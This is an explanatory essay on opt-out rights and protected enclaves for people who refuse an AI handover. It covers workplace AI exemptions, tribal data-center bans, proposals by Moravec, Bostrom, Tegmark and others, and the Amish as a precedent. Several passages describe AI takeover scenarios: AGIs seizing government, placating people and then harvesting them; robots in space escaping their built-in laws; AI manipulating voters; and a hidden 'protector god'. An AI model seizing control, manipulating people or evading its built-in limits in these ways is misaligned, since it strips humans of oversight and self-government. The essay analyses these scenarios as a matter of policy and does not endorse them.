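# Opt-out rights and protected enclaves for people who refuse an AI handover

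## What would it mean to opt out of an AI handover?

In an AI handover, effective control over the world passes from humans to AI systems. This might happen through a decision, such as a treaty or a vote, or gradually, as governments and companies leave more of their decisions to AI systems. Control here means the power to decide large matters such as who holds land and energy, which laws apply, and who commands the armed forces. Humans now decide these matters, mostly through states, but after a handover AI systems would decide them, even if parliaments still met.

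Some people expect an AI handover, fewer want one, and others would refuse it if asked. Several writers have proposed, in different forms, that those who refuse should keep land, resources and a government of their own while the rest of the world goes ahead. A dissenter is a living person who refuses to let AI systems replace, govern or alter them under a handover. An opt-out right is an enforceable claim to stay outside the arrangements that a handover creates. An enclave is a territory that the makers of a handover set aside for dissenters, with its own resources and some degree of self-government. The outside power is the AI civilization, or group of AI civilizations, that surrounds an enclave and could overrun it.

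Most of the difficulty with an opt-out right is in making it enforceable, because human states enforce nearly every right that people have now.

### Handover and takeover

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligent life. The journalist Sigal Samuel wrote about the people who hold it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), and Vox described a podcast with Samuel as a conversation about a growing movement that regards AI as "humanity's rightful successor". Successionists differ in their views, and according to the paper *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), some explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but are open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion around an AI godhead, is an odder case.

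The view that humanity should hand over to AI combines the claim that AI systems should govern with the separate claim that they should replace humanity. Someone could happily let an incorruptible AI run the tax office and the army without wanting people to die out. Dissenters can also differ over which claim they reject. Some mainly want their descendants to go on existing, while others will not accept an AI government however well it treats them.

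A handover could happen without successionists, though. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in May 2026 that the company wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) interprets this statement as an attempt to calm fears about layoffs. Even if every developer sincerely wanted to build only tools, officials and managers might still delegate one decision after another because the AI decides faster or better, without anyone voting on the handover as a whole.

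In a voluntary handover, people who hold power give it to AI systems when they could have kept it. Before they do, humans still have bargaining power and can make an opt-out right a condition of the deal. If AI systems instead seized power by force, an enclave would exist only if those systems chose to allow one.

The same event can be a voluntary handover for some people and a conquest for their neighbours. One scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begins when two AGI systems (AIs with roughly human-level or better ability across the board) announce themselves as a new government. More than a few percent of humanity, but less than half, decide to accept. A world war follows between those who accept and those who refuse, and the side with the AGIs wins. The scenario is fictional and is not evidence of how likely such a war is.

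Persuasion would also blur the line between a voluntary handover and an imposed one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the risk that an ideology might persuade humanity, without violence, to give up setting its own goals. An opt-out right is meant for the people who remained unpersuaded and would still have to live under a government they had not agreed to.

### Four ways of staying out

People already opt out of AI at four quite different levels. Arguments about a handover tend to shift between these levels, so this section covers them in order, from the least demanding to the most.

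The most modest way to opt out is to decline to use AI. *New Yorker* writer Jia Tolentino, for example, has never used ChatGPT. *You Don't Have to Use AI*, an essay in *The New Atlantis*, defends that choice and calls it the Bartleby Option, after the clerk in Herman Melville's 1853 novella who answers his employer's instructions with "I would prefer not to". On this view, the refuser owes nobody an explanation. In *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, Paris (2026) hopes that AI will not become ubiquitous if enough people avoid it. Paris also observes that users struggle to turn AI off in their email and search engines, so even this modest refusal depends partly on what other people build.

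The next step is exemption, in which a state legally releases a person from one rule but keeps its authority over them. Erin Maus, a software engineer at a tech entertainment company in North Carolina, got something close to this from her employer in 2026. In April she asked to be excused from using AI, citing ethical and environmental objections. Maus is a Unitarian Universalist, a member of a pluralistic religion that stresses the inherent worth of every person. The company agreed in mid-May. She now writes and reviews her code by hand, Futurism reported.

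David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, got a similar accommodation on 25 September. He is a humanist who objects to handing his thinking and decisions over to generative AI. The university had not required him to use it, but he asked in advance because he feared it would. Mollman (2026) explains in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* that the accommodation is narrow. Durman need not use AI to do his own work, but he may still have to attend meetings that involve it, cooperate with colleagues who use it and submit documents through sites that run on it.

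Both requests rested on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires American employers to accommodate sincere religious practice unless doing so causes undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court made hardship harder to claim by requiring employers to show substantial increased costs for their particular business. The law also covers some ethical beliefs that don't involve a god, so a humanist could apply.

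Neither case sets a precedent, because neither went to court. Sargeant and VanFleteren (2026), two lawyers who write for employers, note in *For Some Workers, AI Resistance Is a Matter of Faith* that Maus's company agreed before she had made any legal claim. In *The right to not use AI at work*, Nugent (2026) finds both stories somewhat overblown and sums them up as "bosses and staff agree on how to do jobs". Van Witsen (2026) reports that Whittney Barth, who directs a centre for law and religion at Emory University, believes the law should protect such workers. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has ruled on a comparable refusal, upholding a worker's religious objection to a biometric hand reader.

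A further step is for a whole community to live apart while remaining under the law of the country around it. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, suggested something like this on the *Decoder* podcast in October 2026, when he said that "a lot of humanity may choose not to live at the technological frontier". He compared them to the Amish, Christian communities in North America that limit the technology their members use. According to Harding's report in the Daily Wire, Gates expects robots to build houses, grow food and do surgery unless the world slows AI down drastically, and he thinks most goods and services will then need no human labour. He was describing a choice about how to spend one's days in such a world, not a transfer of political power. In the same interview he said that responsibility for AI must lie with governments, which presumably means human ones. He also said that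 the Amish are not a large group, while the one he pictured is far larger. A country may be less willing to let half its citizens live apart than a few rural districts.

At the highest level, a self-governing territory refuses on behalf of everyone in it. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma did so in a limited way on 7 March 2026. A start-up had asked the tribe to sign a non-disclosure agreement about a data center, a large building full of computers that run AI. Chebon Kernell, a member of the tribe's General Council, helped organize an emergency town hall and wrote a resolution against the project, which the council passed by 24 votes to none. According to Native News Online's *First Tribal Council to Block Data Center Development on Tribal Lands*, the resolution imposes a moratorium on generative AI technology and large data centers on the tribe's lands, and it bars even "inquiries" and "discussions"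 with would-be builders.

The Cherokee Nation followed in August with a ban on the largest data centers, according to Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026). In the tribe's survey, 64 percent of respondents opposed data centers, though 73 percent used generative AI, Tom's Hardware reported. The tribe claimed the right to decide what happens on its land, and a territory can evidently do that without each of its residents refusing AI.

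### Why the lower steps do not settle the higher ones

When Maus, Durman and the Amish opted out, a human state remained in charge, and it was stronger than the employer or developer they wanted to keep at a distance. Their cases therefore don't show that opting out of an AI handover is a solved problem. If Maus's employer had turned her down, she could have gone to a federal agency and then to a court, which could have given orders to the company. The Amish rely on the same courts and on the same army. The Seminole moratorium also exists within an American legal order that recognizes the tribe as a government.

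A handover removes the state or leaves it without real power. Dissenters would then want protection from the strongest party in the world. To hold it to a promise, they would need a third party able and willing to punish a breach, and it is hard to see who that would be.

The AI systems might keep the old laws running. If they took over a legal order that included Title VII, Durman might keep his accommodation. But his claim would hold only for as long as the AI systems chose to honour it, and nobody could compel them. The workplace cases are evidence of the restraint of American employers under American law, which is weak evidence about the restraint of anything else.

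Title VII protects a worker's refusal to use AI only if accommodating it isn't too expensive for the employer, and that expense can grow as AI improves. Maus says she finished her coding tasks as fast as a colleague who used AI, so her exemption cost the company almost nothing. An engineer who took ten times as long would be in a weaker position. The University of Kentucky has said that it may review accommodations as technology and jobs change. Sargeant and VanFleteren advise companies to write AI proficiency into job descriptions and to document what an exemption would cost before anyone asks for one. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026), Barth notes that uses of AI that nobody can conceive of today may exist within six months. The employment lawyer Nathaniel Glasser, quoted by Epstein Becker Green, imagines an assembly line with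 AI built into every stage. A worker there who does everything by hand still handles goods that AI helped to make, and if she asks to avoid those goods, her employer may be unable to accommodate her.

Finally, the lower steps concern AI as a tool, and a handover would make it a government. Tolentino can avoid ChatGPT for the rest of her life, but she would still have to follow a tax code written by an AI government. American religious-accommodation law would help little here, because the agency that enforces Title VII does not count social, political or economic philosophies as religious beliefs. "Humans should govern themselves" is, on its face, a political philosophy. Title VII could protect it only as part of a wider religious or ethical creed, and even then the remedy would be a change in the dissenter's working conditions.

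A right to opt out of an AI handover has to be the highest kind of opt-out right, one that attaches to a territory and a government, and it has to work without a friendly state above it. Nobody has an example of a right that does both.

### Security and autonomy

Security and autonomy are two useful tests of any proposed enclave. Security is the likelihood that nobody will destroy the enclave, absorb it or take its land. Autonomy is its ability to make and carry out its own decisions without anyone else's permission. People often treat the two as one thing, "independence", which hides the hardest choices.

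People who opt out of an AI handover could have security or autonomy without the other. For example, an outside power might patrol the sea around an island of two million dissenters, stop every threat and have good reason to keep doing so for centuries. It might also approve the island's budget, vet its schoolbooks and forbid any research it dislikes. The islanders would be as safe as anyone alive, but they would make no important decisions. If the outside power gave up both its patrols and its vetoes, the islanders could write their own laws, teach what they like and build what they can. But if it wanted their land for solar panels ten years later, it could take the land within hours.

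Tribes in Oklahoma live under a mild version of the first arrangement. About half of the state counts as reservation land under the Supreme Court's ruling in *McGirt v. Oklahoma*. But according to KGOU's *As data centers eye Oklahoma, tribes weigh the costs* (2026), a 2005 federal provision lets the state veto a tribe's request to regulate water quality itself, and only the Pawnee Nation, which qualified a year earlier, is exempt. The Cherokee Nation's data center ban covers only land that the tribe owns or that the federal government holds in trust for it. Elsewhere on the reservation, the tribe can only press for consultation, and its chief has said that it will not support large projects there unless it is consulted, Gizmodo reported.

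The tests are separate, but they affect each other. In the scenario of the two AGIs, the survivors of the war live pleasantly under their new rulers, and many fall in love with AI companions whose job is to placate them. They are comfortable but have neither security nor autonomy. They no longer have the authority to investigate matters of national security, so they can't watch out for themselves, and they fail to notice when the AGIs stop needing them and begin to harvest the living world, people included, for materials and fuel. An enclave that keeps every power of decision faces the opposite danger, because it might decide to do something that frightens the outside power.

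## Who has proposed leaving dissenters a place of their own?

Proposals to reserve a place for humans beside far stronger machines predate the current AI boom. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) proposed leaving humans the whole Earth, and later writers have suggested a galaxy, a guaranteed income or something close to a zoo. We can compare these proposals by what humans would keep, who would enforce the arrangement, how long it would last, and whether the people inside it would govern themselves. Most of these writers had all of humanity in mind, not a minority that refuses, so their proposals don't always apply to dissenters.

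### Keeping the Earth

Moravec expected robots with human-level reasoning in the 2030s and thought they would eventually do nearly all useful work. Governments would tax the robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age until most people drew a pension from birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". In the early 1980s, James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had instead suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that own the automated industries. Citizens could squander their stock, while the pensions would last only as long as voters could make the companies pay.

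Moravec thought that once work was gone, people would drift away from big cities and large countries into small communities, which he called tribes. Some tribes would push human life in strange new directions. Others would imitate an earlier period, as the Amish do. Bill Gates also made the Amish comparison in 2026. Moravec's world of tribes looks a little like the world of many voluntary communities that the philosophers Robert Nozick and Chandran Kukathas have defended for human politics.

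Enforcement would rest partly on votes and partly on software. Only humans could vote, so they would write the tax laws. Each company would have a powerful planning system, but a much simpler set of built-in judgments would determine which outcomes it pursued, and voters could require those judgments to include all of corporate law, with its human rights provisions. A company built this way would have no motive to cheat, though it might find creative readings of the rules. If a rogue company appeared anyway, "police" clauses would make the other companies cut off its services or use force against it, and antitrust clauses would split up any company that grew too large. The guarantor, the third party that would punish a breach, is therefore the other companies, which humans have programmed to discipline one another.

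The humans in Moravec's scenario govern themselves, with two limits. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away and lose its income. The companies would also compete for customers by building ever better models of human psychology, and Moravec expected them to manipulate people with small cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Voting protects people less than it seems to when companies can steer them that well.

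Moravec's scheme treats dissenters better than most later ones. The people who want to change have to leave, so someone who refused to let machines alter them would need no opt-out right. Anyone on Earth could improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. To go beyond those limits, a person would have to give up legal standing as a human, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space, and complete freedom once there.

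The scheme also depends on denying the vote to machines far cleverer than the voters. Moravec had few qualms about this, because engineers can build a robot to enjoy serving, whereas a slaveholder has to use force and indoctrination on a human. A successionist who thinks advanced machines might matter more than people would object to denying them the vote.

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview with the science fiction writer Charles Platt, Moravec admitted two weaknesses that bear on how long the arrangement could last. One concerned robot companies on Earth, under human supervision. Platt asked whether they would steal from each other and cheat on their taxes, and Moravec pointed to the police and antitrust clauses. Platt objected that a second set of rules to deal with breaches of the first still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and he said that everything would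 depend on how well people crafted the machines and the laws.

Moravec had no remedy for the other weakness, which is in space. High taxes on large, dangerous facilities would push companies to move their research to the asteroids, where robots need no air and no regulator is watching. When a parent company went bankrupt, its research division would carry on alone. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". With no human voters to direct them, the orphaned machines would redesign themselves, and their built-in laws would matter less and less. They would compete for matter and sunlight, outgrow the robots on Earth, and eventually want the planet. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt.

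Moravec suggested that the police clauses might grow into a planetary defence. But the defenders would be Earth's heavily taxed and restricted companies, and he expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's economy, so the defence would probably weaken over time. He put the comfortable retirement at around 2050 and the wild growth in space at 2100 and beyond. He gave no date for humanity's end, but he expected it to be painless. He thought the machines would be curious enough about their origins to recreate human society as a simulation, which they could do with little effort, but people who had refused to live under machines would hardly consider that a place of their own.

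Platt also asked about people who don't want any of this. "They'll get used to it," Moravec said, adding that they could live wherever and however they liked. He said progress would arrive through the market, and nobody would have to buy a robot. But earlier in the same conversation he had said that progress "is inflicted on people" as evolution is. Both remarks are probably true of his scenario, since a household could decline the robot, but its refusal would have no effect on a bankrupt company's laboratory on an asteroid.

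### Keeping a galaxy, or a share of one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much larger offer in *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing what goals to give a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost all intellectual work. One option is to have it work out what is objectively right and do that. Bostrom warned that if the right act is whatever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die.

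Bostrom's compromise, quoted by the statistician Olle Häggström (2014) in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, would set aside "a small preserve, say the Milky Way" for humans and devote the other hundred billion galaxies to pleasure. Humans would keep about 0.000000001 percent of the galaxies. The same share of the Earth's land would be roughly 1,500 square metres, a fifth of a football pitch. The Milky Way is still enormous, with at least a hundred billion stars. The tiny share mainly shows how little the outside power would give up.

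The preserve would exist because the makers of the superintelligence had built it into the AI's goals, and only the AI would be strong enough to defend it. Bostrom imagined civilizations there lasting for billions of years, but he didn't describe how they would govern themselves. He also hoped that the inhabitants would have the chance to "develop into beatific posthuman spirits", so unaltered people would share the galaxy with beings who might come to surpass them. Dissenters who wanted to stay human would need another border within the preserve.

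Häggström argued that Bostrom couldn't have the preserve and also claim to place great weight on morality. In his example, Bostrom is writing the last lines of the AI's program and must choose between a universe made entirely of hedonium and one with the Milky Way left out. Everything outside the Milky Way is the same in both cases, so only what happens inside it should affect the choice. The Milky Way might hold either 10^24 beings who thrive or 10^45 beings who are happier still. If pleasure is really what counts, choosing the smaller number would be a far greater wrong than any other in history. Bostrom would presumably reply that humanity had already given up nearly all of the universe. Häggström thinks this is like excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive.

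Häggström admitted that he shares the preference for the preserve and disputed only Bostrom's description of it as a highly moral choice. They disagree about whether to judge a sacrifice by the fraction of the good that survives or by the total amount lost. This matters for any enclave, however small, because an AI that counted totals, as Häggström's argument does, would have a reason to take the last galaxy too. Humans in the preserve would be safe only if the AI's makers had deliberately told it to stop short of what it judged to be the best outcome.

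A version in which people own space as property appeared in 2026. In *AI 2040*, a long scenario by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, the US and China agree in 2029 to stop racing each other to superintelligence, and it arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario on 9 July as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to the LessWrong post *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the scenario's epilogue turns the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI into permanent property rights over the resources of space. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, and a permanent underclass remains, though it is rich by 2026 standards. The post's author would be grateful for that future, which is far better than the one they expect, but refuses to accept the permanent inequality as the default.

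*AI 2040* also suggests that every probe leaving to settle another star system might have to carry a "nightwatchman" superintelligence, which would stop the colony from sending out its own probes to seize what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* develops the idea. Distances in space are so vast that a galactic capital couldn't monitor its colonies or punish violations after the fact, so something local has to prevent them. Forethought therefore wants every inhabited star system to have a governance system that nobody can challenge and that enforces respect for property with complete reliability.

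Of all the proposals, the nightwatchman in *AI 2040* comes closest to giving dissenters a guarantor, but it would also place an AI they could never overrule in the middle of their territory. Many dissenters might tolerate a nightwatchman that only guarded borders. But *AI 2040* also aims to rule out torture and slavery in space, and it acknowledges, in a line quoted by a commenter on its Alignment Forum page, that advanced AI might have to work out "the precise bounds of this". An AI that decides what counts as slavery might soon be deciding how strictly a religious community can raise its children.

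Property has another drawback for people who want to stay together, because owners can sell. If each member of a community owned part of a star system, the community could disappear one sale at a time without anyone breaking a rule.

### Living under a guardian

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Conn (2017) summarized all twelve for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. The scenarios are possibilities for readers to weigh, and several are unpleasant. Several leave humans a place, and five of those bear most directly on dissenters.

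In the libertarian utopia, property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs (who are part machine), uploads (minds running on computers) and superintelligences. In the book, the Earth has machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones, so dissenters could live apart. They would be safe on their own land as long as the superintelligences respected their property rights, but Conn mentions no court or police force that could make them. Dissenters would also have to avoid ever selling that land, even if nobody needed their labour. The egalitarian utopia has humans, cyborgs and uploads but no superintelligences, so it lacks the power that dissenters fear most. It guarantees everyone an income but abolishes property, and without property it is hard to see how unaltered people could keep an area to themselves.

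Three other scenarios give a single very powerful AI different degrees of control. In one, a superintelligence acts as a gatekeeper whose only goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence. It interferes with human life as little as it can, so humans would decide nearly everything else for themselves. But technological progress would stop forever, and because the gatekeeper's veto would cover the whole planet, dissenters who wanted to build a superintelligence would have nowhere to go.

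In the protector god scenario, a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful AI maximizes human happiness, but it intervenes only in ways that let people keep feeling in control, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. People have plenty of security but only a feeling of autonomy. They couldn't opt out either, because it is difficult to refuse a government you doubt is there. In the zookeeper scenario, the bleakest version, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans alive, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. They keep only their lives, and the AI decides how many of them there will be.

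Of Tegmark's scenarios, the closest to successionism is "descendants", in which AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit. People come to see the AIs as worthy heirs, as parents might see a child who is smarter than they are. Conn's summary includes no dissenters.

### What present-day successionists offer

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has organized people around a similar idea, which he calls the Worthy Successor. Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* quotes his definition of it as an AI so capable and morally worthy that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humans, run the government and settle the future of life. In mid-2025 he gathered researchers and philosophers in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. According to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he said the subject was "posthuman transition",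 not AI that would serve humanity forever as a tool.

The phrase "gladly prefer" in Faggella's definition sounds like a test of consent, but the definition doesn't specify whose preference counts. If half the world gladly preferred the new government and the other half didn't, the definition wouldn't provide the second half with a territory, an exemption or a vote.

Faggella held another symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, which Vox reported on the following May. He told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? This argument gives no weight to humanity itself, only to the consciousness it carries. Leaving a province or a planet to unaltered humans would take almost nothing away from the spread of consciousness,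 so Faggella could easily allow it. But he would have no particular reason to insist on it, and the people living there would need someone to insist on it when matter and energy grew scarce.

A biologist who was there told Vox's reporter that AI should work out how to merge humans with machines and then control its own evolution. He said only a select group of humans would move on to the next stage. It isn't clear whether he thought the others would die or stay as they are, but he did not describe them as having a claim to anything. A researcher from a major AI company went further and said that human extinction would be fine with him "on the cosmic level", since the AIs had learned from human text. These were remarks over drinks, and not everyone agreed. Some guests wanted to keep a version of humanity going, and Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued from the stage that AI should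 remain a tool.

Faggella's podcast has the same range. One episode, titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", features the British astrophysicist Martin Rees. People can step aside and go on living, so the title at least leaves room for an enclave.

Some people in these circles want territory for themselves. Vox reports that several of the technology leaders it links to successionism are seeking sovereign colonies beyond the reach of democratic governments. It names Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos as favouring colonies in space, and Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen as favouring "startup cities" or "network states" that corporations would build on Earth. This is roughly Moravec's arrangement, in which the people who want to go fastest move out, except that Moravec made them give up their claim on the Earth first.

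Even writers who reject successionism may not have unaltered humans in mind when they promise humanity a future. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that much of Silicon Valley wants posthumans to take over from the biological species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of us. Torres is a fierce critic of these people and the charge is broad, but it fits Bostrom's preserve, with its posthuman spirits. It also suggests that a useful check on any offer of a future "for humans" is to ask whether someone who declined every enhancement could still live there and have a say.

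Another group wants AI to take control but also wants humans to survive. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found this view, known as handoverism, to be common among people who work on AI in San Francisco. She found hardly any concrete account of how it would work, though she considered *AI 2040* the most concrete, and she couldn't see where most of humanity would get to consent. She also quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who would tell an AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Under that instruction, dissenters would get whatever the AI thought best. That might be a generous territory, but they would have no right to it, because they could not hold the AI to it.

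AI companies don't offer dissenters terms, since they deny that they are planning a handover. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejected the idea in late November 2026, though Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is fair to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, believes that most of the companies know people don't want a handover, and that these companies have no better plan for what happens after superintelligence. A company in that position has little reason to draft an opt-out clause, since the draft would imply that a handover was planned.

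Williams also notes that the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public. If that is true, an enclave designed for a small minority would be far too small, because most of the world would want to live there.

### The proposals side by side

Most of these proposals are scenarios or thought experiments rather than draft laws. Moravec came closest to an institutional design, with a tax, a citizenship rule and an exit payment, but he too was describing a possible future. The AI Futures Project makes detailed policy recommendations, but it lists its plan for governing space separately, under "Speculative Analysis".

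| Proposal | What humans keep | Who enforces it | How long it lasts | Whether they govern themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retirement on Earth | The Earth, pensions from taxes on robot companies, and the vote | Companies with built-in laws, which police one another | Until unsupervised machines in space want the planet | Yes, though companies can manipulate the voters |
| Bostrom's preserve | The Milky Way, about one galaxy in a hundred billion | The superintelligence, through goals its makers gave it | Billions of years | Bostrom describes no government |
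| Tegmark's libertarian utopia | Whatever they own, including human-only zones | No named enforcer; superintelligences would have to respect property | As long as owners don't sell and the AIs respect their titles | On their own property |
| Tegmark's egalitarian utopia | A guaranteed income, in a world without property | No named enforcer | No stated term | Probably, but with no territory of their own |
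| Tegmark's gatekeeper | Everything except further technological progress | One superintelligence with a single goal | Forever | Yes, apart from the ban on superintelligence |
| Tegmark's protector god | Happiness and a feeling of control | A hidden, nearly all-powerful AI | As long as the AI keeps its goal | Only in appearance |
| Tegmark's zookeeper | Their lives, for some of them | An omnipotent AI | As long as the AI wants them | No |
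| AI Futures Project's property in space | Shares of space that they can sell | Possibly a "nightwatchman" superintelligence on every probe | Permanently, unless they sell | Within limits that an AI would enforce |
| Faggella's Worthy Successor | No stated share | Nobody | No stated term | No, the successor controls the government |

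## What do the Amish show about living apart from a dominant technology?

Hans Moravec and Bill Gates both thought of the Amish when they imagined people who would stay behind the technological frontier. The Amish still travel by horse and buggy in a country full of cars, they end formal schooling at about fourteen, and most of the people they raise stay in the community as adults. But living inside the United States gives them four advantages: a state protects them, their neighbours want little that they have, they can use outside markets and hospitals, and they are free to accept one machine and refuse another. The Amish are an encouraging precedent for people who refuse an AI handover only if some of those advantages would survive it.

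### How a district decides

No central Amish authority rules on technology. Each church district, a congregation of a few dozen families, keeps its own Ordnung, the largely unwritten rules on dress, work and machinery that members promise to follow. The journalist Erik German (2026), in *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, counts some 2,600 Amish churches across the country, each making its own decisions about hardware and software. Members meet twice a year, before communion, to reaffirm the Ordnung, which gives them a regular chance to change its rules.

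According to *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, the media scholar Ems studied Amish settlements in Indiana for three years from 2012 and came to think of the Amish as "technology-agnostic", because they care little about how a device works and a great deal about what it would do to the community around its owner. The ban on driving cars makes sense by this test, because a car would let someone live and work much farther from their congregation than a horse does. "Not using cars is a way of keeping us together," a worker at a gazebo company near Lancaster, Pennsylvania, told Granville and Gilbertson for *In Amish Country, The Future Is Calling*.

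Amish communities often reach a compromise over a new technology by trying things out. According to Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), elders discuss how the technology is likely to affect family, community and spiritual life, and then experiment. They allowed telephones but kept them out of the house, in sheds where people go to do business. When mobile phones arrived, some communities tried permitting them only in buggies. Similarly, many districts let a farmer mount an engine on a hay baler to run the machinery, as long as horses pull the baler through the field. This saves labour without giving him a vehicle he could drive to town.

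### The black-box phone

In one of Ems's cases, about 100 construction crews left a single settlement every day for jobs elsewhere and needed to make calls while away. Many members had already bought cell phones. Several ministers wanted them to give the phones up because they feared that private text messages would make affairs easier and that smartphones would give people access to pornography.

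Neither fear had much to do with talking on the phone, so the settlement was able to develop a solution, the black-box phone. This is a landline telephone attached to a box that connects it to the cellular network. It draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter, and one version sat in a plywood case so that crews could take it on the road. It can't send texts or reach the internet. It is deliberately awkward to use, because the whole crew shares it, other people hear the calls, and it is too bulky to carry in a pocket.

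When a business owner showed Ems a prototype on her first day of fieldwork, people in the settlement were still arguing about it. The ministers hoped it would make personal cell phones unnecessary. But Ems repeatedly met people who owned cell phones against their church's rules, and one of her closest contacts, a minister, had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She sees this as members adapting the rules to their work through long conversations with their families and ministers, rather than as hypocrisy. That is a generous reading, and a rule that many members quietly break may also be disappearing.

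Much of the pressure to adopt technology comes from business. Michigan Public (2013) reported that the Amish have adopted technology faster as more of them have become entrepreneurs instead of farmers. Ems describes a furniture maker whose customers, mostly not Amish, gradually moved all their ordering online. He didn't use the internet, so his business was at risk until he found a service that turns emails into faxes. In 2005, Allen Hoover, a member of a related horse-and-buggy Mennonite group, built a computer for people like the furniture maker. It handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices but has no internet connection, sound or games. Hoover told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells roughly 400 a year and that some communities banned it for being too much like an ordinary computer.

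### What the law lets them keep

The Amish can make these decisions because American law allows them to. The best-known case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Some Amish parents kept theirs at home after eighth grade, and a county court fined them five dollars each. The Supreme Court ruled for the parents. It accepted that high school would expose teenagers to values that threatened the Amish way of life. It also found that one or two more years of classes would add little, since the Amish trained their teenagers for farm and household work and had supported themselves for generations. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because he thought the children's own wishes mattered.

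The Court limited this protection to religion. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a way of life based on purely secular reasons would not qualify, however admirable. His example was Henry David Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond out of personal philosophy. A dissenter who refuses AI rule because they believe humans ought to govern themselves is closer to Thoreau than to Jonas Yoder.

The Amish exemption from Social Security is a different kind of protection because it depends on Congress. Many Amish object to the programme because they believe the church should look after its own members. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of religious groups that hold this belief, provided that the group had existed since 1950 and supported its dependent members. The exemption was cheap to grant because anyone who takes it also gives up the benefits.

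Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, tested the limits of the exemption by refusing to withhold Social Security taxes from his Amish employees' pay or to contribute the employer's share. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court accepted that paying would violate his faith but ruled against him. The justices reasoned that a national tax system could not work if every denomination could challenge it. They added that people who choose to go into business can't impose the limits of their conscience on the rules that bind everyone else in that business. In 1988 Congress extended the exemption to Amish employees of Amish employers. Because this protection is a statute and not a constitutional right, a later Congress could repeal it.

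### Where the current disputes stand

The general rule has become less favourable to religious objectors since *Yoder*. Under *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a state may enforce a neutral law that applies to everyone, even if it burdens someone's religion. Courts are much stricter with the state when officials show hostility to a religion or can grant exemptions case by case. The Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act (2000) also makes governments justify land-use rules that substantially burden religious practice. Largely for these reasons, the Amish now have better prospects in disputes over buildings and sewage than over vaccination.

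In 2022 Mille Lacs County, Minnesota, began accepting building permit applications only online. First Liberty (2026), a legal institute that represents two Amish congregations there, wrote to the county in August with a Harvard Law School clinic and a private firm. According to their letter, the county accepted paper again only after a state legislator stepped in. The county now charges $50 for a paper application, and hardly anyone except the Amish files one, according to First Liberty. The county also refuses permits to Amish families who won't meet all of its modern building requirements.

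Many families built without permits. Officials responded with citations, criminal charges and arrest warrants, and one man went to jail. He had lived in his house for about five years, according to his lawyer's interview in *First Liberty* (Hallowell, 2026). The county's ordinance allows officials to exempt buildings, and lawyers for the Amish argue that this discretion means the county must meet the strictest constitutional test. All of these details come from the Amish side. The lawyers gave the county until 8 September to reply. By 18 September the county would say only that its lawyers could not comment on ongoing cases, and the dispute was still open, with warrants outstanding. The Supreme Court is due to decide in a separate case, *St. Mary's Catholic Parish v. Roy*, how easily challengers can subject a neutral local rule to the strictest test, according to NACo (2026), the national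 association of counties.

The sewage disputes have mostly ended well for the Amish, though slowly. In 2013, Fillmore County, also in Minnesota, began requiring septic systems for gray water, the wastewater from washing and bathing. The Swartzentruber Amish, an especially conservative group, sued in 2017. A state appeals court sided with them in July 2023 and sent the case back for an order in their favour (Los Angeles Times, *Court sides with Amish*, 2023). First Liberty and its partners relied on that ruling in their letter to Mille Lacs.

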